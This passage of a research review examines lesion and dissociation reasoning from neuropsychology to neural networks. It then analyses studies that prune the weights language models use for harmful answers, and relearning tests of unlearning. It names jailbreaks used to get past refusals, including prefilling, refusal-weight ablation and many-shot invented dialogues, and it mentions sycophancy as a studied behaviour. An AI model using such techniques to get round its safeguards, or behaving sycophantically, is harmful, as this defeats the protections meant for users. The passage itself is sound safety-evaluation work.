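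The effect is largest when the tests are short. The intact network formed only 20 of the 26 irregular plurals correctly. If a lesion has an independent 30% chance of spoiling each of those 20 words, the score will have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points from sampling alone. For the roughly 800 regular verbs that the network knew, it would be under two points. Much of the scatter among irregular nouns could therefore come from testing so few words.

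This network may also not have been typical. Juola and Plunkett lesioned it at the stage of training when its overall performance was worst, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. Many of its words presumably only just met the threshold for a correct answer. Even so, hardly any copies did far better on irregular verbs than on regular ones, the pattern that Bullinaria's account makes unlikely. Their result is best read as a warning about rare cases and small tests. It doesn't show that a large, repeatable effect from a lesion at a chosen site is due to chance.

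Juola and Plunkett add that chance would produce dissociations between any groups of words, including groups with no theoretical significance. As a simple control for larger models, a researcher could split the test questions into two arbitrary halves and measure how strongly the same lesions dissociate them. A difference between text and pictures should be well outside the range found with arbitrary halves before researchers try to explain it.

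### What single units do

In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) trained twenty networks, each with 16 hidden units, on Bullinaria and Chater's strings. They then removed one hidden unit at a time and compared the resulting errors with that unit's role in the intact network. In an average network, removing any one of about five units left it better at the rule than at the exceptions, and removing any one of about four others left it better at the exceptions.

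In the network that Medler and colleagues describe in detail, ten units each encoded a single digit of the input, and three encoded the patterns that trigger the exception. Removing one of the ten generally did more harm to performance on the regular strings, and removing one of the three did more harm to performance on the exceptions. Three other units had no interpretable role, and removing them made little difference. By Bullinaria's standard, the units in these small networks have become modules. This is compatible with Medler and colleagues' argument that a double dissociation requires some functional localization, meaning that parts of the network have specialised. Training can produce this specialisation without the builder designing it in.

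A second task showed the limits of inferring that specialisation from behaviour. A network with nine hidden units learned to classify logical arguments. When Medler and colleagues removed a unit they call H5, the network made 192 errors, all on arguments containing "if … then". Removing H6 instead also caused 192 errors, all on arguments containing "not both … and". This was a clean double dissociation. The activity of H6 matched its apparent function, but H5 responded to both kinds of argument. The other units could still handle "not both … and" without H5, so the errors showed only part of H5's role.

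Researchers searching for harmful capabilities tend to assume that a damaged part plays no role in an ability that is spared. H5 is a counterexample, and a model with redundant copies could provide many more. Chater makes a similar point with an invented case. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. Writing and fruit-picking dissociate in both directions, although an uninjured person uses legs and right hand for both, and the tasks differ only in which of these has a backup. A vision-language model might likewise use the same components for text and pictures, but have a backup for one component when the question is in text and for another when it is a picture.

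### Resource artefacts

Damage can also impair one task and spare another because the first needs more of the same resource. Davies quotes an observation by Karl Lashley, who studied brain lesions in rats. Destroying more than 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but a rat could lose as much as 50% and still run a simpler one. It would therefore be a mistake to look for a cortical area dedicated to complex mazes.

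A rat experiment of that kind yields only a single dissociation. Neuropsychologists call it a resource artefact when a mild lesion and a severe one together look like a double dissociation, as in the made-up model scores of 70% and 50% after one lesion and 20% and 40% after the other. Shallice's criterion excludes this artefact. If more of a single resource never makes either task worse, the patient with more of it left must do at least as well as the other patient on both tasks, so the two can't each be ahead on one.

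Virginia Marchman's 1993 network for English past tenses seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater's rule, because its irregular verbs survived damage better than its regular ones. But she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often. Frequent practice also pushes the sums away from the threshold, so Bullinaria attributes her result to frequency outweighing regularity. He reproduced it by giving some irregular items 20 times the practice of some regular ones. As he increased the damage, performance dropped first on the rare regular items, but then became worse on the frequent irregular ones. In *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*, Bullinaria sees no conflict with ordinary neuropsychological practice, since Shallice had already warned that crossovers of this kind don't imply separate modules.

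Bullinaria then looked for a stronger exception and found one. He trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. At a ratio of around 30, he could choose one lesion that spared mostly irregular items and another that spared mostly regular ones, so that each damaged copy did better than the other on one kind of item. This meets Shallice's criterion in a fully distributed network. The inference can no longer rely on the network having a single resource, because removing hidden units and removing connections reduce performance on the two kinds of item at different rates, and no single number describes how much is left.

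In his reply to the supposed counterexamples, he therefore accepts that large distributed networks can show double dissociations if two factors, such as regularity and frequency, are carefully balanced and the researcher uses two kinds of damage. Such a balance is plausible because rare irregular words tend to become regular or drop out of a language, so the irregular words that survive are often common ones. A multimodal model also probably met a given fact more often in text than in pictures during training, or the reverse, and that alone could explain a difference in how well its answers to the two kinds of question survive damage.

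### Impure tasks and reversed association

Researchers want tests that measure only one process, but nearly every test draws on several. Chater gives the example of two athletes with blisters, one from throwing the javelin and one from putting the shot. Each has trouble with one event but not the other. Both events use almost the whole body and the same hand, but they press on different parts of the skin. An observer who could see only the javelins and shots in flight might conclude that the athletes have two separate throwing systems.

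The psychologists John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988, which they called reversed association. It doesn't require pure tasks, but it does require at least three conditions, such as three differently damaged copies of a model. Suppose that they score as follows:

| Copy | Text questions | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 20% |
| Y | 60% | 50% |
| Z | 75% | 35% |

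Both scores rise from X to Y, but from Y to Z the text score rises and the picture score falls. If both scores depended on a single underlying quantity, and each always rose or always fell with it, a plot of one score against the other would slope the same way throughout. Here the slope reverses, so at least two quantities must have varied, provided the differences are larger than the sampling error.

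The third condition rules out the possibility that two opposite results come from a single quantity that helps one task and harms the other. For example, a model that becomes more inclined to refuse will do better on a test of refusing dangerous requests and worse on a test of answering harmless ones. Two copies that differed only in how readily they refuse would therefore look doubly dissociated.

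CAV and PW pass this stricter test if healthy readers serve as the third condition, because healthy readers do better than either patient on both kinds of word. Bullinaria's carefully balanced network also passes, since the intact version gets everything right. Neither case establishes that the two kinds of word have separate stores. In Plaut's simulation, the number of surviving connections varied at two sites, and both sites process both kinds of word. Reversed association is good evidence that more than one quantity is involved, but it doesn't show much about what those quantities are.

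### Circularity and the best explanation

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone made a more basic complaint in their 2001 paper *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* They argued that the search for dissociations already assumes that modules exist. Researchers look for "pure" cases, patients who have lost one module and nothing else, but they need a theory of the modules to decide which patients are pure. When a patient has an extra deficit that doesn't fit the theory, they can exclude the patient or postulate another module, so the lists of exclusions and modules both keep growing.

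Their main example was reading aloud. Bullinaria gives the scores of two well-known patients. KT read 100% of regular words and invented words, such as "wint", but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that readers have one route that applies spelling rules and another that looks up whole words. Suppose that someone with WB's difficulty also has trouble repeating invented words after hearing them. A believer in the two routes could exclude that patient as an impure case and wait for a purer one. A sceptic could say that the damage is to speech sounds in general and that there was never a separate reading route. They can't use the dissociation to settle the dispute, because they disagree about which patients are examples of it.

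A version of this problem arises when researchers choose which neurons to lesion in a model. If they define "text neurons" as the ones whose removal most harms text answers, then the finding that removing them harms text answers follows from the definition. Choosing the neurons with one set of questions and testing the lesion with another addresses the crude form of this mistake, but it doesn't test the assumption that text and pictures are the right categories. The comparison with arbitrary halves helps somewhat with that.

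Davies replies that the critics are attacking a rule neuropsychologists never needed. Evidence doesn't logically entail the theory that explains it in any science, and he notes that nobody writes papers dismissing reaction times as evidence. The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz had already written of "the logical insufficiency of double dissociation" in 1968. Davies treats the inference as one to the best explanation, so a network that produces a double dissociation without modules only adds another candidate explanation, which researchers then have to compare with the others using everything else they know.

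This answers the charge that the inference is invalid better than it answers the charge of circularity. Davies himself lists modularity among the working assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology. But a working assumption can be rejected if a rival explains more, as the reading patients illustrate. Bullinaria's networks, which have only one route from spelling to sound, learn both regular and irregular words. When damaged, they reproduce KT's pattern, including the type of error, such as pronouncing an irregular word as though it followed the rule. They don't reproduce WB's pattern. WB's single dissociation therefore provides most of the evidence against a one-route network, and KT's adds little. Chater agrees that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence when a whole class of models cannot produce it. For the hypotheses about vision-language models too, how well a result rules out a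 particular way of storing a capability matters more than whether it is a double dissociation.

### Neurons or subspaces

All of these experiments removed units or connections. A network can also spread two functions over the same units and still keep them apart, which a toy example makes clear. Suppose that a network needs one number, $a$, for text questions and another, $b$, for picture questions, but that its two neurons hold mixtures of them:

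$$h_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Switching off $h_1$ leaves only the difference between $a$ and $b$, and switching off $h_2$ leaves only their sum. Neither number can be recovered from the sum or the difference alone, so each lesion damages both abilities, and an observer would report an association. But $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ is exactly $a$, so a researcher who subtracts only that combination from the neurons' activity removes $a$ without harming $b$. The text and picture functions were separate, but in directions that didn't coincide with single neurons. A set of such directions is called a subspace.

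Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this on recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and carry activity from one step to the next. The networks learned 11 simple tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. Saha and colleagues chose two of these tasks because they share no computational requirements. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

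They used networks with two different activation functions, the formulas that convert a unit's input into its output. With one called softplus, 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks. With one called tanh, only 30% did, and earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks lack modules. Saha and colleagues then looked for a matrix $Q$ that converts the activity $h$ into three blocks,

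$$Qh=[z_A,\,z_B,\,z_{\text{rest}}],$$

such that $z_A$ alone holds enough information to perform task A, and $z_B$ enough to perform task B. To make a lesion they set one block to zero at every step and converted the result back with $Q^{-1}$. They scored each pair of lesions with an index that takes account of both the selective impairment and the collateral damage.

| Allowed form of the lesion | Softplus network | Tanh network |
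|---|---|---|
| Single units, chosen by their specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces at right angles, found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, whether the two tasks dissociate depends entirely on the form of the lesion. Ablating subspaces gives a clear double dissociation, but ablating units in the same trained network does not. A more thorough search for the best assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08, so anyone who had ablated only units would have reported that the two tasks share mechanisms.

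Bullinaria's reply to the counterexamples relies on "fully distributed" networks, in which no single unit or connection contributes very much. He damaged these networks at random and found no double dissociations. This shows that individual units have not specialised. Separate functions could still occupy separate subspaces, because random damage has almost no chance of removing one subspace and leaving another intact.

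A search that rewards separation may impose it on a network that had none, which is the circularity that troubled Van Orden and his colleagues. Saha and colleagues measured the effects of their lesions on data that the search had not used, and report control experiments in which flexible transformations revealed existing structure rather than creating it. The choice of tasks matters more for multimodal models. Unrelated tasks ought to be separable somewhere, but answering a question about a named object is nearly the same task as answering it about a picture of that object.

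The evidence from larger networks is also of a different kind. In Swin-Base, a vision model, Saha and colleagues found one subspace for a picture's content and another for its artistic style, judging the separation mostly by retrieval. A picture's nearest neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. When they used single units instead of subspaces, the ratio was 1.1, which is hardly any separation. They found a similar contrast between grammar and meaning in language models. But retrieval measures where information lies, not whether the model uses it. They say the missing experiment is to remove the content subspace and check whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

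The leftover block, $z_{\text{rest}}$, also contained information about the tasks. Some of this information seemed to be shared between the tasks or to duplicate what was in the other blocks. Removing the subspace for a harmful capability could therefore leave a usable remnant that isn't specific to any modality.

### Lesions that can be repeated

Neuropsychologists usually study patients one at a time because averaging patients makes sense only if their injuries are the same in every respect that matters, which nobody can know in advance (Davies, following Caramazza). With a network, researchers can repeat the same lesion as often as necessary, or vary one aspect of it and hold the rest fixed. Juola and Plunkett suggest that this may make networks better evidence about how a system breaks down, because researchers can describe the results as averages rather than as a collection of odd cases.

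Researchers can use random lesions to check whether a dissociation is just an extreme case picked from many. Suppose a researcher damages one part of a model and claims it is the part that answers dangerous questions in text. They can compare that lesion with 1,000 random ones of the same size and kind. If only four of the random lesions separate text from pictures as sharply, the probability of doing as well by chance is about 0.5%, counting the chosen lesion among the 1,001. If 200 do, chance is enough to explain the result. Few of the patient studies could include such a comparison, since no one knows how many unremarkable patients the neurologists passed over.

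A researcher can undo a lesion in a network by restoring the original weights, which should restore the original scores, and then apply the second lesion to the same network. This isn't possible with patients, who also change between the injury and the test. Bullinaria points out that patients often improve rapidly after brain damage and that damaged networks relearn quickly too. Relearning tends to favour whatever the network learned most easily the first time. In extreme cases, he says, it could turn a double dissociation into a single one or the reverse. An experimenter can test a network before it has relearned anything and again afterwards.

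Researchers who damage a network on purpose also know where the lesion is, while neuropsychologists often have only a rough idea of where a patient's lesion is. Davies argues that knowing the location can make a double dissociation more useful for choosing between psychological theories.

Researchers with enough computing time can make practically as many lesions as they like, but they may still have too few questions, because people have to write good tests of dangerous knowledge. The virology test has 107 questions that need no image. At an accuracy of 50%, a score on that many independent questions has a standard deviation of almost five percentage points, and more lesions won't reduce it. The number of networks is also limited. Medler and colleagues trained twenty from different starting weights, and Malharin and Magnuson trained ten. A large vision-language model costs so much to train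 that researchers usually have only one, and they can't learn by lesioning it whether a second training run would have put the same capability in the same place.

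## Pruning the weights that produce harmful answers

The most direct lesion study of a harmful capability is *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which uses text-only language models. They looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer, set them to zero, and tested what else the model had lost. They report a double dissociation between producing harmful content and refusing to produce it. They also found that the damaged models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. The study can't compare text stores with picture stores, but it shows how well a lesion can separate knowledge, production and refusal.

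### How the method chooses weights

Orgad and colleagues call their method behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning. It needs examples of harmful answers, which aligned models normally refuse to give. They therefore disabled each model's refusals first and then had it answer 412 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The loss $L$ on each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. Every weight $w$ then receives a signed importance score, the weight times the gradient of the loss:

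$$I(w)=w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Setting $w$ to zero changes it by $-w$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I(w)$. If $w$ is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score $I(w)$ is −0.1. Removing the weight should then raise the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer about 10% less probable. A single weight in a large model has a far smaller effect. When the scores are averaged over all the examples, the weights with strongly negative scores are the ones that help produce harmful answers, and those with strongly positive scores make such answers less likely.

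Many of the helpful weights are also necessary for ordinary writing. To protect those, Orgad and colleagues scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers from another public dataset, Alpaca. This time they ignored the sign, because a large change in either direction could disrupt normal behaviour. They pruned the set difference

$$S(p,q)=S_{\text{harmful}}(q)\setminus S_{\text{harmless}}(p),$$

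which contains the top fraction $q$ of weights for harmful answers, minus any that are also in the top fraction $p$ for harmless ones.

The pruned weights are about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. For the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%. If the published range covers that model, the second step must have protected at least two-thirds of the weights that scored highest for harmful answers. The lesion therefore removes weights that harmful answers need and harmless ones mostly don't, and leaves the larger set that both need. Orgad and colleagues describe the pruned weights as necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights doesn't work at all.

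### What the pruned models lost

The other two models were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Orgad and colleagues tested all three on five categories of requests from a separate collection, HEx-PHI: adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violation. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1. The score depends on how specific and relevant the answer is as well as whether the model complies, so an answer that agrees to help but contains nothing useful gets a low score.

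Refusals would hide any remaining capability, so the tests included eight jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's refusals. One of them, prefilling, writes the first words of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Another removes the weights responsible for refusal, and the most informative test combines the two.

Under that combination, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness on HEx-PHI from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned 14B Qwen model scored 0.13 and the 32B model 0.46. On AdvBench requests held out for validation, the two unpruned Qwen models had scored 0.64 and 0.66. The best settings reduced harmfulness on those requests by 82% to 95% across the three models and lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, by no more than five percentage points. The lesion evidently works better on requests like those used to design it, and two of the three models kept a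 substantial part of the capability on new requests.

When a pruned model could still refuse, it often did so even after a prefilled opening. When it couldn't, it often wrote repetitive nonsense.

General ability declined only a little. Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 68% to 64%, and the 14B Qwen model's from 69% to 65%. Across a broader set of benchmarks, instruction following dropped most, partly because the pruned models refused too often. On harmless questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models mostly still answered but often apologised first. Developers train models to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the pruning seems to have affected how the models respond to related but harmless questions.

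Pruning weights chosen using one category of harm, such as malware, also substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others. When choosing the weights, Orgad and colleagues left out any examples that also belonged to the category they would test, such as privacy violation. This association could in principle reflect a shared output gate, though not refusal, which the researchers had disabled for these tests. The result fits a shared process for writing harmful answers at least as well as a shared store of harmful knowledge, because writing malware and writing hate speech require few of the same facts.

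### Separability grows with alignment training

Orgad and colleagues repeated the pruning on models at different stages of training. For each model, they looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered TriviaQA accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The most detailed comparison uses OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released copies from successive stages. These stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then direct preference optimization, in which it learns to favour better answers over worse ones, and finally reinforcement learning.

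| Model | Reduction under prefilling | Reduction with refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before alignment | 57% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no explicit safety training | 90% | 40% |
| OLMo, first pretraining stage | 47% | not tested |
| OLMo, supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo, preference optimization | 98% | 94% |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

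Under prefilling alone, harmfulness and general ability already look separable in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning. But the effect shrinks to 39% once refusal is disabled, so most of it came from increased refusal. In a model that can't refuse, the lesion impairs harmful answers only from preference optimization onwards. Separability also varied with size among the Qwen models, where harmfulness and general ability were inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters and easiest to separate at 14 and 32 billion.

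Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training concentrates part of the machinery for harmful answers into a small set of weights. They add that showing whether preference optimization itself is responsible would take a controlled training experiment. A model learns most of what it knows about poisons or computer networks in pretraining, long before this separable set appears. The pruned weights are therefore more likely to govern how the model responds to harmful requests than to store facts about the subject.

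### Generating and refusing

For the second half of the double dissociation, Orgad and colleagues needed a lesion that removes refusal. Their usual procedure, applied to examples of refusals, didn't work well, so they went back to the harmful answers and pruned the weights with the most positive scores, which suppress such answers. Pruning these weights should make harmful answers more likely, while the first lesion prunes weights from the opposite end of the same ranking, which should make them less likely.

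The table gives results for two models. An asterisk marks scores that the researchers obtained only after prefilling the start of the answer. They measured all refusal rates without prefilling.

| Model and lesion | Harmfulness | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, generation lesion | 0.04* | 99% |
| Llama, unpruned | 0.55* | 85% |
| Llama, refusal lesion | 0.73 | 6% |
| Qwen 14B, generation lesion | 0.00* | 100% |
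| Qwen 14B, unpruned | 0.17* | 100% |
| Qwen 14B, refusal lesion | 0.78 | 4% |

Each lesion impairs one behaviour and leaves the other intact or stronger, so the results are a double dissociation by the usual definition. They don't pass Dunn and Kirsner's test of reversed association, because harmfulness rises and refusal falls or stays level from the top row to the bottom for each model. A single quantity, the model's inclination to refuse, could produce every number in the table if one lesion increases it and the other reduces it. The way the researchers chose the weights also makes such a pattern likely.

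That choice isn't the whole explanation. An older method, which Boyi Wei and others published in 2024, uses the refusals themselves to find refusal weights and removes about 2,600 times as many weights. It gave similar results, with a harmfulness of 0.78 and a refusal rate of 11% in Llama.

Better evidence comes from applying both lesions to the same model. If the generation lesion only made models more likely to refuse, disabling refusal should restore the harmful answers. In the HEx-PHI tests, it only partly restored them. Llama scored 0.35 with both lesions and prefilling, compared with 0.67 without the generation lesion. The generation lesion must therefore have damaged something other than refusal. This conclusion follows from the combined lesion and does not require the double dissociation.

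The two behaviours also differ in where their weights are. Orgad and colleagues repeated each lesion in restricted ranges of layers. Five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of each model, were enough to disable refusal as thoroughly as the full lesion. They found no comparably short range for generation. These are the scores under refusal ablation and prefilling when they pruned the chosen weights in only part of the model:

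| Model | First half of the layers | Second half | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

In Llama, most of the effect comes from pruning the first half. In the 14B Qwen model, pruning either half alone leaves harmfulness about the same as with no pruning, while pruning both nearly eliminates it. Redundant storage, with one sufficient copy in each half, would produce this pattern. Contributions from many layers could also produce it if they add up to well more than the model needs, since losing some would then have no visible effect. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations, and Orgad and colleagues say only that the mechanism is distributed. But a researcher who had pruned these weights in only one half of the Qwen model would have concluded that they didn't matter.

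### Recognising and explaining harm

Orgad and colleagues also asked the models whether a request was harmful, and asked them to explain why. At first, the pruned models seemed to have completely lost the ability to explain. Llama refused 100% of the requests for an explanation, up from 50% before pruning, and the 14B Qwen model refused 99%, up from 1%. The same Qwen model also refused 91% of the yes-or-no questions about harmfulness.

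The researchers then supplied the start of each answer. For explanations, this was the first ten tokens (words or parts of words) of an expected response, and for yes-or-no questions, it was a neutral phrase leading up to the answer. Most of the ability reappeared. Another language model rated Llama's explanations 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6 before pruning, and Qwen's 3.9, down from 5.0. Accuracy averaged over harmful and harmless requests fell from about 98% to 84% for Llama and from about 99% to 89% for Qwen. All of Llama's errors were on harmless requests, 32% of which it now classed as harmful.

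So both abilities survived with some damage, but the lesion had made the models much more likely to refuse. Without prefilling, neither model would have explained much. Qwen would also have answered few of the yes-or-no questions, though Llama refused only 18% of them. The prefilled words may also have helped with the task itself, since ten tokens of a good explanation give the model a hint about what to say next.

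The reverse lesions are less convincing. Pruning the weights for explanation in Llama reduced the explanation score to 1.2, but it also made the model's writing about harmful topics largely incoherent and reduced harmfulness to 0.03, so the two abilities declined together. In Qwen the same kind of lesion left an explanation score of 3.7, hardly lower than the 3.9 that remained after the generation lesion. The researchers couldn't selectively remove detection from Llama at any setting they tried. They removed it from Qwen, but the pruned model answered "no" to nearly every question, harmful or not, which may be a bias towards one word rather than a failure to recognise harm. The study therefore provides a good single dissociation for recognition and explanation, and at most a weak double one.

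### How much of the sparing the selection builds in

The pruned models kept their general abilities partly because the researchers had excluded the weights that those abilities need. They also chose $p$ and $q$ to preserve TriviaQA accuracy while keeping harmfulness low, so a good TriviaQA score after pruning was nearly a selection criterion. The result still shows that removing some set of weights can reduce harmfulness while preserving accuracy, which wasn't guaranteed. It doesn't show that the model normally keeps harmful and general abilities apart, since a search for separable ones will leave out weights that both use.

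As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed random weights of the same sizes from the same parts of the model, and almost nothing changed. In a second control, they spared the top-ranked weights and pruned the next ones in the ranking. This reduced harmfulness. Under prefilling alone, the reduction was close to that of the original lesion, but in the Qwen models it was much smaller than the original when refusal was also disabled. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp boundary between weights that matter for harmful answers and weights that don't.

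The third control applied the whole procedure to factual knowledge, using answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions in place of harmful answers. Factual accuracy and harmfulness declined roughly in proportion at every setting, so the method can't selectively remove every ability a researcher might choose. The comparison is somewhat uneven, however. Answering Alpaca's harmless instructions takes general knowledge, so the exclusion step protects many of the weights this control was meant to remove. Harmful answers also require facts. A fairer control would target an ability as narrow as producing harmful answers, for example giving legal advice or writing recipes.

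Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, come closer to this by using the same method to remove sycophancy, meaning here that a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Pruning 1,000 weights reduced it substantially in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and left standard benchmark scores almost unchanged, so sycophancy, like harmfulness, can be reduced with little loss of general ability. But the pruned models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Neither dataset had included such corrections. When the selection was run again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same.

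The most informative abilities are therefore those closely related to the target that the exclusion step didn't protect. Sycophancy failed to separate from one of these. Harmful generation did better, because recognition and explanation largely survived even though neither of Orgad and colleagues' datasets was designed to protect them, but financial advice, which was also unprotected, did not.

The method has a blind spot that matters for redundancy. It scores each weight as though all the others were staying in place. Suppose that either of two weights is enough to produce an answer, and that the loss is

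$$L=(1-w_1)(1-w_2),\qquad w_1=w_2=1.$$

The gradient for $w_1$ is $-(1-w_2)$, which is zero, and the gradient for $w_2$ is also zero. Both weights therefore score zero, but removing them together raises the loss from 0 to 1. Shapira and colleagues point out that a ranking like this can miss weights that matter only together. If a model had two complete copies of a harmful capability, the method could overlook both.

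### Relearning as a test of what remains

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the knowledge had survived by fine-tuning each pruned model on 30 harmful requests and answers. Much of the harmful output returned. They infer that pruning had disrupted the models' ability to produce harmful answers but left most of the underlying knowledge in place. Thirty examples can teach a model to comply and show it what a compliant answer looks like, but they can hardly contain the details needed to answer new requests in five categories.

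The recovery was partial, and StrongREJECT overstated it. When asked for a tool that generates fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama model listed the tool's features and the websites it would support. The pruned and retrained model only named the tool and described it in one sentence. StrongREJECT scored the two answers 0.95 and 0.81. Another language model judged how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. The unpruned models' answers had a median score of 9 out of 10, while more of the pruned models' answers scored between 1 and 4. Some knowledge may have been lost, or 30 examples may have been too few to rebuild the ability to express it.

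One jailbreak also drew harmful answers from the pruned Llama model without any retraining. Its prompt begins with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions. With none of these conversations, the pruned model's harmfulness was 0.001. With 16, it was 0.245, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.218. Examples in a prompt don't change any weights, so the pruned model must still have been able to produce those answers. The pruned Qwen models' harmfulness stayed below 0.05 throughout.

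Relearning became a formal test of unlearning before this study. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, divided the facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the second group from the first. They retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. If the model recovers the second group, it must have retained those facts. For information learned in pretraining, retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

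In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what retraining examples must share with lost facts to restore them. They made a model unlearn the names of invented authors, then retrained it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions with the same wording about different authors. The similarly worded questions restored more names. In one condition, the questions about the same authors restored none, while a little training on the similarly worded questions brought the names back. Those questions never mention the missing names, so the names must still have been in the weights. This fits the idea that retraining often repairs a way of answering, and it may explain how as few as 30 examples could have such a large effect on Orgad and colleagues' models.

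How fast a model relearns is harder to interpret. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters on text without the most strongly medical documents, then measured how much medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The largest filtered model needed only 0.1 million tokens. It had seen very little medical text, but its speed alone would suggest that it already had hidden medical knowledge. The filter wasn't perfect, and some of the improvement probably came from learning the style of medical papers. Another model, which was also trained at intervals to predict medical text badly, needed 2.09 million tokens. Relearning can therefore be slow because something obstructs it, not because the model had less knowledge to recover.

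The remedy is to compare the unlearned model with one that never learned the material. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in multimodal models, gives the same amount of retraining to the unlearned model and to a reference model trained only on the data to be kept. If the unlearned model recovers the material faster than the reference model learns it, this suggests that information remained. High accuracy after unlimited retraining isn't evidence of this, because any capable model can learn the material eventually.

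A model that fails to relearn also needs to be checked for general damage. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested copies of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. After modest retraining, a copy treated with RMU, a widely used unlearning method, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some other copies seemed to resist retraining only because unlearning had badly damaged their general abilities.

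Orgad and colleagues had no reference model, because nobody has a version of Llama trained without text about malware. Their argument depends on the content of the recovered answers, as Deeb and Roger's does. If an answer contains correct details that weren't in the 30 examples, the knowledge must have survived pruning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies similar reasoning to 18 unlearned concepts, retraining on paragraphs that omit the answers to the test questions. Orgad and colleagues' case would be considerably stronger if they scored the recovered answers for specific facts instead of overall harmfulness.

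### What a multimodal version would have to add

The nearest multimodal counterpart concerns refusal. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten vision-language models for neurons that cause them to refuse. They found between 48 and 130 neurons per model using written requests, and at most nine using harmful pictures. Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful written requests by an average of 43 percentage points, and refusal of harmful pictures paired with a neutral question by 20. Ablating the picture neurons had no consistent effect on new material. The text neurons therefore help control refusal in both modalities, but these results don't show where the models store the harmful capabilities that refusal holds back.

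Two parts of their design would be useful in a study of generation. To isolate the contribution of a picture, they paired every image with the same neutral request to list the steps of the activity shown. They also searched for neurons three times, silencing the ones they had already found before each new search. In one model, the three searches found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Repeating the search exposes backup neurons that stay inactive while the main ones are working. It wouldn't find the pair in the two-weight example, because neither weight has any effect on its own and the first search would find nothing to silence.

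A multimodal version of the pruning experiment would need two sets of examples in which the model gives the same harmful answers, one set with written requests and the other with pictures. It would also need harmless examples in both modalities for the exclusion step. When choosing the text lesion, the researchers would have to leave harmful picture questions out of the protected set, because including them would guarantee the dissociation they hoped to find. After each lesion, they should check that the model can still identify what is in a picture. They should also disable refusal separately for each modality, since a jailbreak that works on text may not work on images.

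Even then, a shared loss would be ambiguous. The score measures how each weight affects the words of the answer, and the backbone writes those words whether the request was text or a picture. Both searches could easily find the same weights for writing harmful answers, even in a model with separate stores of knowledge. Short factual questions would help, because answering a question such as "which of these two chemicals is more toxic?" requires knowledge but almost no harmful writing. If the pruned model answers such questions correctly in both modalities but still can't produce instructions, the lesion has again damaged its ability to write harmful answers.

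Relearning could then test for a shared component. The researchers would retrain the pruned model on harmful answers to written requests only, then test it with pictures on facts absent from the retraining examples. If the model regains its answers to picture requests faster than a reference model that never learned the material acquires them, the text training has repaired something that both kinds of request use. If only the answers to written requests return, the damage probably included a part specific to pictures, which could be either a store of knowledge or a route to one.

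## Unlearning harmful behaviour in one modality and testing it in the other

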